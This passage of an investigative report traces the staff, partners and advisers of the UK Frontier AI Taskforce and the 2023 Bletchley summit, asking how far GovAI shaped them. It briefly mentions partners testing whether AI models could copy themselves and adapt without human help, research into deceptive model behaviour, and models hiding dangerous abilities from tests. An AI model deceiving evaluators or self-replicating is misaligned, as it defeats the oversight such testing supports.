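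Ties to companies do not determine what someone will advise. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed new burdens for the companies to which some of its authors were connected. The proposal doesn't prove their independence, since critics of the frontier approach feared it would concentrate power, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival. Whittlestone's later record is somewhat better evidence. In February 2024, when the government was still holding back from binding rules, she and two CLTR colleagues publicly warned of "considerable risks to moving too slowly". If she had taken up the secondment by then, it had not kept her from criticising the department.

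Kemp's rule would also have excluded many of the people who understood frontier models in 2023, because they worked for the companies that built them or for research groups that collaborated with those companies. DSIT would have had more impartial but less knowledgeable help. It seems more sensible to let people from such groups explain the technology or help organise a summit, but exclude them from decisions about particular companies. Without knowing what GovAI's secondees did at DSIT, outsiders cannot tell whether the department applied this narrower restriction.

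The same department faced the question again under Labour. openDemocracy revealed in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty had placed staff in DSIT. The Tony Blair Institute had hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them straight back to their old job. openDemocracy described this as a potential loophole in the rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

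## Where the Taskforce's staff and advisers came from

Ian Hogarth published two progress reports as chair of the Taskforce, on 7 September and 30 October 2023. He wrote them partly to attract recruits, so he named many of the people he had already brought in. Apart from ministers and the technology executives he quoted, he named 19 people who staffed, advised or worked with the Taskforce, which makes 20 including Hogarth.

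"None known" in the last column means that no post at GovAI or FHI turned up in that person's published biographies. The person may still have held one, because biographies can easily omit short stays.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Main or previous post | GovAI or FHI post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology founder and investor | None known |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Prime minister's private office | None known |
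| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford, machine learning | None known |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | Cambridge, machine learning | FHI intern, 2016 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher and adviser in DSIT | Cambridge PhD student; earlier Mila, Montreal | None known |
| Jade Leung | Research team | OpenAI | Co-founded and helped lead GovAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Work on AI's social effects | Humane Intelligence; earlier Twitter | None known |
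| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair, advisory board | Entrepreneur First; chair of ARIA, a state research funder | None known |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Mila and Université de Montréal | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI | FHI research associate, 2021 |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser | None known |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None known |
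| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security | None known |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | GP; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None known |
| Divya Siddarth | Secondee | Collective Intelligence Project; earlier Microsoft | None known |
| Saffron Huang | Secondee | Collective Intelligence Project; earlier DeepMind | None known |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Led a partner's work | Trail of Bits; earlier OpenAI | None known |
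| Jeff Alstott | Partner's researcher | RAND | None known |
| Christopher Mouton | Partner's researcher | RAND | None known |
| Dan Hendrycks | Partner's researcher | Center for AI Safety | None known |

Of the 20, only Leung is known to have held a post at GovAI. She arrived from OpenAI in October, after Hogarth had announced nearly everyone else.

Krueger and Christiano had worked with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), but not in its governance group. In the summer of 2016, FHI listed Krueger among the interns working with Owain Evans, one of its researchers. Evans ran an internship programme in machine learning and AI safety, according to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*. He wrote a paper with Krueger and others about AI systems that incur a penalty for finding out how well they are doing. This was technical research, and the Governance of AI Program didn't start at Oxford until 2017.

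Christiano's connection was more recent but probably looser. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and a research associate at FHI. The FHI title was compatible with a full-time job elsewhere, since Dafoe had held it in 2016 while working at Yale.

Other institutions matched or exceeded FHI by this measure. OpenAI had once employed three of the 20 (Leung, Christiano and Khlaaf). Mila, a Montreal research institute, also had three (Bengio, Krueger and Rajkumar), and GovAI had one.

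### Rajkumar, Gal and Krueger

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in June. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD at Cambridge to join the department in April. Hogarth credited Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, with recruiting him.

Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and then an AI researcher at Mila. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, describes him as a senior policy adviser to the technology secretary and credits him with co-founding AISI and co-creating the summit and Britain's supercomputing programme. People usually supply such biographies themselves, but Hogarth had made a similar, vaguer claim in September 2023, writing that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts to invest in AI safety.

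Rajkumar is now a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin initiative, but he took up that post after leaving government, so he does not count as an Oxford recruit.

Yarin Gal kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he became the Taskforce's research director. Whitehall has long recruited professors as scientific advisers while they keep their university jobs. The Taskforce needed someone who could judge technical work and attract other researchers, and a well-known professor could do both without any training in AI governance.

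David Krueger's role is less clear. He led a Cambridge research group on deep learning and alignment. Hogarth wrote that Krueger would work with the Taskforce as it planned its research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called this a "consultative role". By 1 November, Krueger (2023) was describing himself in *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* as "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce". His role may have grown over the previous eight weeks, or the Taskforce may have used the title loosely.

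The Taskforce's main task was evaluating frontier AI, a science that Krueger said was immature and lacked established best practices. A model might pass a test and then show a dangerous ability when someone found a new way to prompt it. He also thought it might be impossible to predict how a model would behave once users had retrained it on new data or connected it to other tools.

Krueger had studied under Bengio at Mila, and he advised Rajkumar's PhD at Cambridge. All three were among the best-placed AI researchers around the Taskforce, and Rajkumar, the youngest, was the first to enter government. Rajkumar may have recommended the other two, although Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and hardly needed a recommendation.

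### The staff Hogarth did not name

Most of the research team never appeared by name. In the first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce gave only some of their former workplaces:

- DeepMind and Microsoft;
- Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that does technical research on AI safety;
- the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement on extinction risk in May;
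- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

GovAI and FHI are missing from this list, even though Hogarth was choosing names that would impress other researchers and many people in AI safety would have recognised both. But he was describing engineers and technical researchers, and GovAI mainly trained people in policy.

GovAI alumni were more likely to be among the Taskforce's policy staff, who received much less publicity. Ministers told Parliament in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the research team would sit alongside a dedicated team of civil servants. Hogarth named only one member of that team, its director, Ollie Ilott, and praised his skill at building teams. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and then Sunak's domestic private office.

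Max Kaufmann writes on his website that he was on AISI's founding team and started its work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He had studied computer science at Cambridge, been a research intern at Berkeley and worked with Owain Evans, who supervised Krueger at FHI seven years before the Taskforce was set up. Kaufmann lists no post at GovAI.

John Lidiard moved from the government to GovAI, so he is not an example of GovAI supplying the government with staff. According to GovAI's *John Lidiard*, he was a senior policy adviser on digital technology and supported AISI's evaluations of misuse before he became a Research Scholar. Ben Clifford, the Research Scholar who worked with officials on the summit and AISI, is a better candidate, but his formal position is unclear.

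The public record therefore shows one certain GovAI alumna in the Taskforce and perhaps a few others with looser ties to it. A complete staff list might show that some policy officials also came from GovAI, but there would have to be many of them for GovAI to be a main source of staff, since the research team already drew on at least five other organisations.

### Eleven partner organisations

The Taskforce didn't have to hire everyone whose help it wanted. By 30 October it had 11 partner organisations:

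- **ARC Evals** tested whether AI models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It had already done this for OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Redwood Research** worked on technical AI safety.
- **RAND** joined the same work on risks from the next generation of models.
- **Trail of Bits**, a security firm, studied how frontier AI could affect cybersecurity. Khlaaf led its work, having run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model, Codex.
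- **The Collective Intelligence Project** worked on tests of AI's effects on society.
- **The Center for AI Safety** helped the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community before the summit.
- **Advai**, a British company, tested AI systems for weaknesses.
- **Gryphon Scientific**, an American consultancy, specialised in biosecurity.
- **Faculty**, a London company, built AI systems for businesses and government.
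- **Apollo Research** looked for deceptive behaviour in language models and advised on the risk that people could lose control of AI.
- **OpenMined**, a non-profit, built software that would let governments and outside researchers work together on AI safety.

GovAI was not one of them, though Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, is now a GovAI affiliate. GovAI does not give the date he became one, so it is unclear whether he was an affiliate in 2023.

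The partners Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty had contracts to study how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well existing safeguards worked, according to NETPark's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The Taskforce planned to use their findings at the summit a few weeks later. A consultancy that already employed biologists could start at once, while the government would have needed months to find and vet its own.

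The Collective Intelligence Project is the only organisation recorded as lending named people. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, came on secondment to design social evaluations, which examine how a model affects people and institutions. In an interview with Scott in *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang said she had spent a few years in AI research at DeepMind before they founded the project, and that Siddarth had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer. The project aimed to give the public more say in how companies develop AI.

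Huang has since moved to Anthropic, where she studies the effects of AI on society, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. She has worked for two of the companies whose models the Taskforce prepared to test, one before her secondment and one after.

ARC Evals had the closest tie to the Taskforce's leadership. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran, and later became independent as METR. METR's *Paul Christiano* records that he was also a technical adviser and board member there. So in September 2023 he was advising the Taskforce while it worked with part of his organisation.

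### The authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*

A list of posts can miss ties that people formed through shared work. Co-authorship is one way to look for these ties, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has 24 authors, is the obvious place to start.

Two of the authors (8%) were working in or with the Taskforce by the time it became AISI on 2 November. Leung had joined its staff, and Siddarth was on secondment.

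A looser count would add Jess Whittlestone, whose planned secondment was to DSIT rather than specifically to the Taskforce. It would also add Shahar Avin, who came too late for the stricter count. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where he is a researcher, announced in May 2024 that he would join AISI on secondment to lead a new grant programme. Including both brings the total to four, or 17%, but covers a longer period and a wider part of government.

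Tantum Collins, another author, is harder to classify. He is an affiliate of both GovAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, and GovAI's *Tantum Collins* lists him at Harvard for the 2023–24 academic year. An affiliation with a partner organisation doesn't show that he worked for the Taskforce. Several more authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which had promised the Taskforce access to their models, but by that standard almost anyone in the industry would count as a colleague.

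Four authors listed GovAI as an affiliation: Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager. None of them is known to have joined the Taskforce. Leung was at OpenAI when the paper came out, and Siddarth was at the Collective Intelligence Project.

Co-authorship also showed only a weak connection in this case, since two people listed might barely have spoken. Anderljung and colleagues explained that contributions ranged from writing to giving detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop, and that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

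The share also depends on which paper is used. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, the 2023 paper on dangerous-capability testing, has 21 authors, according to CSER's page *Shahar Avin*. Four of them (19%) were among the people Hogarth named: Bengio, Christiano, Leung and Siddarth. That is more than twice the share for *Frontier AI Regulation*, as one might expect, since *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* is about the Taskforce's main task.

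Some of these people had already worked together on *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a 2020 report on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety. The report had 59 authors, including Bengio, Khlaaf, Krueger, Leung and OpenMined's Trask. Three years later, Bengio was an adviser to the Taskforce, Khlaaf was a researcher at one of its partners, Krueger helped plan its research and Leung was on its staff.

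The Taskforce did recruit from a connected circle that was wider than GovAI, but the overlap does not show why. Few people had published on testing advanced AI for dangerous abilities, so any government seeking such people in the summer of 2023 would have hired many of the same ones. Insiders hiring their friends would have produced the same overlap. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which qualified outsiders applied and were turned down. BusinessCloud reported that hundreds of people applied for the technical posts, but DSIT has not published who they were.

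### Objections to a narrow circle

Jack Stilgoe, who helped lead the policy work of Responsible AI, a publicly funded research programme, said in September 2023 that he was worried about "the diversity of the taskforce". He said it would be "really, really bad" if a narrow range of interests captured its agenda. Mhairi Aitken, who studied AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, thought the Taskforce gave too much weight to industry, which in her view often overlapped with effective altruism. She wanted it to listen to civil society and to communities that AI affects.

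Both objected to the Taskforce's priorities as well as its staff. A team of people who fear catastrophe will tend to test for it, and may spend less time on biased algorithms or misuse of personal data. Aitken thought the attention to existential risk was a dangerous distraction from the regulation that present-day AI needed.

The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, made a more personal case shortly before the summit. It described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and examined four people:

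- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had taken investment from two founders of DeepMind.
- Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three commitments since 2016.
- Christiano had worked for OpenAI until 2021, and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Krueger had received about $2.3 million in grants from funders linked to effective altruism.

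These ties differ widely in kind. Google's money went to a large research institute, and academic grants usually pay for students and computing as well as salaries, so neither sum shows how much Bengio or Krueger gained personally. The Citizens asked whether such links had helped people get their posts, but offered no evidence that they had. There was more reason for concern about Christiano, because he had worked for a company the Taskforce would test and the Taskforce had chosen part of his organisation as a partner. It was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Byline Times asked DSIT about this for its article *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, but DSIT did not respond.

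The Citizens did not mention GovAI. It complained about money and outlook, and there were more connections of this kind than the lists of former posts suggest. Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, and had funded Krueger. At an effective altruism conference in London in June, Clifford had encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. Someone from this circle could join the Taskforce without having been at GovAI.

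Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that the movement served AI companies. Its spokesperson, Michael Levine, said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many organisations it funded now supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Levine's reply answers the charge of working for the companies but not Stilgoe's concern, since he would have had reason to worry about a team of like-minded people even if they had no ties to industry.

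The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy and said that Clifford was not part of the core movement. It also denied that its AI policy was narrow, citing the range of views it had received on its March white paper. More than 400 people and organisations responded to that consultation, but they were commenting on plans for regulation and had no say in whom the Taskforce hired. In an October press release reproduced by UKPOL, the government said the Taskforce had recruited from "all areas of the AI ecosystem", but the range it gave, from security to computer science, was mostly technical.

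Hogarth had written that appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and the usual rules on jobs after government service. IBTimes UK reported in *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* that board members served in an individual capacity, with restrictions on procurement deals involving their companies. The government stated the rules most fully for Hogarth himself, who had previously invested in Faculty. When it announced Faculty's contract in October, it said that he and DSIT were responsible for identifying and dealing with any actual, potential or perceived conflict. Byline Times asked DSIT what its policy meant in practice for everyone else and got no reply.

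The appointments are a better defence than the spokespeople's statements. Four of the seven board members, three national security officials and a practising family doctor, had no evident link to effective altruism. Chowdhury, whom Hogarth announced in October, had led Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of machine learning. Her work for the Taskforce and the secondees' work on social evaluations both dealt with the kinds of social harm that Aitken thought the Taskforce was neglecting.

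Nobody on the board came from a trade union, a consumer group or an organisation representing people harmed by AI. The Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce the same week to press for laws protecting workers.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT announced that the Taskforce's research team would become the initial core of AISI and that the Taskforce's advisory board would stay on. DSIT also promised to build an interdisciplinary team around them, and said that companies and civil society organisations had already offered to lend staff.

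## Who prepared the Bletchley Park summit

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, which left his government about five months to prepare it. The G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already discussing AI, and critics complained in June that Britain was adding another process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

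The summit's organisers set the agenda and negotiated with other countries. Seconded staff worked inside DSIT, outside advisers sent officials ideas or commented on drafts, and guests attended the event. None of the known organisers had held a post at GovAI. People from GovAI served as advisers or attended as guests, and those it had seconded to DSIT may also have worked on the summit.

### The organisers

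Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI, but does not describe his day-to-day work. He had been a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, founded a technology start-up in 2014 and later sold it, and became a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board in 2020. He took up his post at Oxford only after leaving government.

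Sunak also appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as representatives for the summit. Diplomats call such representatives sherpas because they do the negotiating that gets leaders to a summit. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, is a different person from GovAI's Ben Clifford.

Black was a career civil servant on leave at Oxford, where he was Heywood Fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, the university's school of public policy. The school is not involved in GovAI.

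Matt Clifford described the preparations to MPs on 8 November, two days before his appointment ended. The transcript, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is a detailed first-hand account, though he naturally wanted the summit to look like a success. He said he had arrived in DSIT ten weeks earlier, which would be around 30 August. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, so officials and Downing Street had probably settled most of them before he arrived, unless he had been helping informally over the summer.

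Sunak did some of the diplomacy himself. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on 19 October that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

Civil servants in DSIT did much of the remaining preparation. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, gave evidence alongside Clifford and said the same officials who set up the summit had been contributing to the G7's talks on AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce said that by the end of October it and the summit team had dealt with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level. Clifford said the organisers spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly at first and then daily.

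The organisers had to decide what to do about China. They invited it to the first day, which they kept broad, and split the second day into two tracks. Donelan chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of AI companies and governments that Clifford called "like-minded", and this produced the agreement on testing models.

Aaron Bell, a committee member, asked whether China had refused to sign the testing agreement. Clifford replied that the organisers had never meant to include China. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, that western ones did not serve customers in China, and that such intrusive testing depended on long-standing security cooperation.

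### Four demonstrations

The Taskforce supplied the summit's scientific material. Its researchers and their partner organisations prepared ten-minute demonstrations on four kinds of risk:

- misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm;
- harm to society, including bias and discrimination;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- unpredictable progress, where a new model turns out to have abilities that nobody expected.

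The organisers used the demonstrations to open roundtable discussions on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the roundtables' chairs, begins with the session on misuse. Clifford described the content of only one demonstration to the MPs. In it, researchers varied the cues they gave a model about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed working class.

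That example counters part of the complaint that the Taskforce cared only about distant catastrophes. Clifford told the committee that he considered bias a safety risk, but conceded that the summit had focused on catastrophic risks and that countries disagreed about how broadly to define safety.

The demonstrations were preliminary work. Hogarth had predicted that they would be the most compelling presentations of frontier risks any government had given so far. Mian was more cautious afterwards and told MPs that much of the research had not been peer reviewed. When the committee asked to see the presentations, he promised only to come back with an answer.

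GovAI was not one of the Taskforce's partners and had no known part in the demonstrations.

### Memos and government papers

GovAI's main contribution was advice. It reported that in 2023 it offered "extensive advice to UK policymakers" and produced "a number of memos", but did not give the memos' titles, dates or recipients. It is unclear how much officials relied on them.

GovAI's published work shows what it could have told officials that year. Its researchers asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to assess 50 statements about what companies building very advanced AI should do, and found broad agreement on many of them. According to GovAI, the results circulated widely among policymakers in Britain and the European Union. In another GovAI report, researchers argued that the risks of open-sourcing, which means releasing a model for anyone to use and modify, might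 soon outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. Clifford called open-sourcing one of the hardest subjects in the summit's negotiations, and the participants did not settle it.

The government published its own papers in the week before the summit. A panel of eight people reviewed the main one on risks, *Frontier AI*. Two of the reviewers, Bengio and Christiano, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and a third, Sara Hooker, had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with Anderljung. None of the eight is known to have held a post at GovAI. The panel only commented on *Frontier AI*, and the government noted that the paper did not represent the reviewers' views.

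Officials defined frontier AI in that paper as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government's September definition had resembled the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* because it also referred to dangerous capabilities. Officials left that reference out of the new definition, so on this point the government's wording moved away from GovAI's as the summit approached.

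The Government Office for Science wrote a longer companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting experts between April and September, a process that began before Sunak announced the summit. The paper's acknowledgements list more than 50 contributors, so being named there is weak evidence of any one person's influence.

A third paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, set out nine practices that AI companies could adopt. GovAI's survey covered similar practices, and officials who had seen it could have used it. But GovAI mentioned neither this paper nor the papers on risk in its account of its 2023 policy work. It was keen to show donors its influence, so it would probably have mentioned a substantial credited role, though it could easily have left out a few comments on a draft.

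### CLTR's separate routes

After the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank where Jess Whittlestone worked, wrote that it had contributed to *Emerging Processes* and reviewed parts of it, especially on how companies report on their models, share information and manage risk.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had started months earlier. *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* describes its talks with several DSIT teams and the workshops it ran with RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI on the governance of foundation models. The Centre wanted companies to make promises that outsiders could check, and governments to commit to requiring companies to report on their work. It also feared that the summit would revolve around national leaders and the heads of AI companies, and asked for independent experts to be involved beforehand, when most of the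 agreements would take shape.

Politico reported that CLTR also briefed No. 10 on the regulation of frontier AI. No other published account of the briefing is known, so it is unclear what CLTR recommended or whether anyone acted on it. If Politico was right, CLTR could put its case to the prime minister's office without having staff there, a kind of access that a list of former employers would not show.

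By November, Whittlestone of CLTR had taken up her weekly secondment to DSIT. She was there to advise on the government's continuing approach to regulation, so she should not be counted among the summit's organisers.

### Guests at Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives attended the summit. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes GovAI, CLTR and the Blavatnik School among the academic and civil society organisations. It also includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on harms AI already causes, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

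GovAI reported that it "offered remarks at the summit itself", but did not say who spoke or in which session. Negotiators had almost finished the main texts by then. Countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and the UK government had published its papers the week before. A speaker could still have influenced a roundtable, or the list of ideas that governments agreed to discuss later.

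Officials had also consulted organisations in advance. Mian named the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, and said DSIT had held events and discussions with the last three. He said a second, "quite small" set of organisations had supplied technical expertise, but did not name them.

### What Garfinkel and Heim proposed

GovAI's best-documented contribution is a public article by Garfinkel and Heim, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* It drew on a small expert workshop that GovAI had held "without government involvement" and under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *On the UK Summit*, a round-up of the event and its preparation, dates the article to 10 July, eight weeks before the government published its objectives.

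Garfinkel and Heim sorted the participants' suggestions into six possible outcomes and gave examples of each. They did not present these as a consensus, and GovAI treated the article as their own opinion.

They wrote most about China. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into serious talks on governing AI, since the G7 and the OECD would leave it out. They argued that China was still forming its policy and would be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write. One participant disagreed and thought China's presence would make the summit less productive. Other delegates might also speak less freely. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that side meetings for smaller groups could partly solve this, and the organisers did use separate meetings.

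The table compares the six proposals with the five objectives of 4 September and with what had happened by the end of the summit. The results come mainly from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

| Proposal, 10 July | Closest objective, 4 September | Result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statements by states | A shared understanding of the risks and the need for action | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Close |
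| First steps towards new international institutions | A process for international collaboration; joint safety research | *State of the Science* report agreed, 2 November; no permanent international body | Partial |
| Promotion of British AI policies abroad | None | Guidance for companies, 27 October; AISI launched, 2 November; no licensing plan | Partial |
| Commitments from AI companies | Safety measures for individual organisations | Seven companies' safety policies, 27 October; testing agreement with nine companies, 2 November | Partial |
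| Greater awareness of risks and policy options | A shared understanding of the risks and the need for action | Discussion paper, 25 October; four demonstrations, 1 November | Close |
| Annual summits and further talks | A process for international collaboration | Summits planned in South Korea after about six months and France after about a year | Close |
| None | Showing how safe AI can be used for good | £80 million programme for AI in Africa | None |

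Three of the six proposals match the results closely. The other three match only in part, but they are more informative because they show which detailed suggestions were not adopted.

Garfinkel and Heim thought Britain could present plans for licensing AI developers, but ministers presented none. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. The next day, Mian confirmed to the committee that there were no current plans for one. Several participants at the summit said governments would eventually have to put companies' voluntary promises into law, but they left the subject for later meetings.

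The companies also promised less than the article had suggested. Its examples included spending a minimum share of their resources on safety and pausing development if a model did badly in certain evaluations, but neither was among the joint commitments at Bletchley. Clifford stressed that even the agreement on testing models was not binding. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he told MPs.

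The closest thing to a new international body was the panel for the *State of the Science* report, a review of the evidence on frontier AI that Bengio agreed to chair. The countries at the summit would nominate the panel's experts. Clifford compared it to the UN's climate panel, but DSIT would provide the new panel's small secretariat, and the countries had agreed to only one report.

Garfinkel and Heim had suggested annual summits in their article, but the organisers secured the next one for about six months later because they expected more powerful models to come out in 2024.

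### Why the matches do not show influence

The article came before the objectives, so it could have influenced them. But the government had already announced some of the same aims in June, when it said the summit would consider the risks of AI, discuss how countries could reduce them together, and give countries a platform to develop a shared approach. Garfinkel and Heim quoted this announcement near the start of their article. The first two objectives mostly restate the June announcement, so ministers did not need GovAI to suggest them.

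Organisations other than GovAI made overlapping proposals. The Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter calling for a pause in training large models. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* put a common understanding of the risks first among three aims. CLTR was asking for firmer commitments from companies.

The same method could also credit an organisation that wanted a rather different summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, urged the government to define safety broadly enough to cover many kinds of harm and many types of AI. The organisers held a roundtable on harm to society, and Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety issue. Someone could credit the institute for this, but the organisers might have included the subject because of press criticism, requests from other countries or their own judgement.

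Several of the closest matches were outcomes that almost any diplomatic summit would produce. Governments usually issue a joint statement and, if the meeting goes well, agree to hold another. Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content only to put AI safety on the international agenda. Garfinkel and Heim's minimum goal, a statement that extreme risks were a global priority, was about as modest.

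The government could also have influenced the article. GovAI was advising officials that year, so Garfinkel and Heim may have heard what the government was considering and included it, which would explain why the article matches the summit. Keeping officials out of the workshop's organisation would not have prevented this.

An unusual proposal would be better evidence than a common one. The best candidate is their suggestion that Britain publish guidance for companies on releasing and scaling up models, and that companies adopt scaling policies. The government did publish guidance on responsible scaling and asked companies to explain their own policies. But Anthropic already had a scaling policy by the time of the summit, so officials could have taken the idea from the company.

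*Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by GovAI researchers Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, called the first summit "largely a success". One of the paper's six authors, Ben Clifford, had worked on that summit with the government, so this was partly an insider's verdict. They would also have had reason to be pleased if the summit had met their aims for reasons unrelated to Clifford's work.

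The UK government wrote in September that its objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation", but did not say who it had consulted. No one has published a dated GovAI memo whose wording appears in a later official draft, or an organiser's recollection of using GovAI's advice. Either would be much stronger evidence than the article. Matt Clifford and Mian did not mention GovAI in their evidence to the committee, but no MP asked them about it.

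## Jade Leung's path from Oxford to AISI and Downing Street

Jade Leung has risen higher in the British government than any other known GovAI alumnus. She joined the Taskforce in October 2023, was AISI's chief technology officer by May 2024 and also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She left both jobs at the end of September 2026 and is now AISI's vice-chair.

### A thesis on who controls strategic technologies

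*Jade Leung (engineer)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes Leung as an engineer by background and lists degrees from Auckland and Cambridge and a Rhodes scholarship in 2016. It is a weak source, though Leung thanked the Rhodes Trust in her doctoral thesis, submitted at Oxford in July 2019.

In her doctoral thesis in international relations, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) asked whether states, companies and researchers struggle over powerful new technologies in a regular pattern. If they do, the history of earlier technologies should help predict the politics of AI.

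She limited the claim to what she called strategic general purpose technologies. These have uses across the economy, as electricity does, and can also substantially affect national security. Governments therefore care who has them, but by 2019 global companies were developing most of them, and those companies put profit before any one country's interests.

Leung's model has three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each defined by its goals, resources and constraints. The state writes the rules but needs technology that firms own. Firms want to sell worldwide but have to stay on good terms with the state. Researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce, and they value the freedom to publish and to move between countries. The actors cooperate when one has something another needs and come into conflict when their goals clash. Leung expected the balance to shift as a technology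 passed through three phases.

She tested the model on three technologies developed in the United States, then applied it to AI:

| Technology | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
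| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Still to come in 2019 |

Leung found that in the historical cases, the state relied on firms for the most advanced commercial technology, and the state and firms both funded research. As each technology matured, the state consistently tried to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people and products to foreign adversaries.

From this she predicted that AI companies would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, and that states would tighten control through measures such as export restrictions. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, even though recent protests by AI companies' employees seemed to show the opposite.

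Leung used only three cases. She chose them herself and decided where each phase began and ended, which made it easier to find a good fit. She did devote part of a chapter to where history had departed from the model. The phases varied greatly in length, so the model gives the order of events but not their timing.

The thesis applies better to the United States than to Britain because all its cases are American. In 2023 the British government mainly wanted to examine models that foreign companies had built, which is a different problem from controlling an industry at home. But the state's dependence on firms applied to Britain too, since AISI relied on developers for access to their models. The prediction about researchers fits Leung's career less well, because the British government hired researchers and gave them a say in policy, though it could still be right about researchers outside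 government.

The thesis was partly a product of GovAI. Duncan Snidal supervised it, but Leung singled out six colleagues at GovAI and FHI for thanks, including Garfinkel, for his thinking on AI as a general purpose technology, and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, for her knowledge of American export controls. Dafoe, who ran GovAI with Leung, was one of the two examiners. GovAI lists the thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, among its research papers.

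### GovAI and OpenAI

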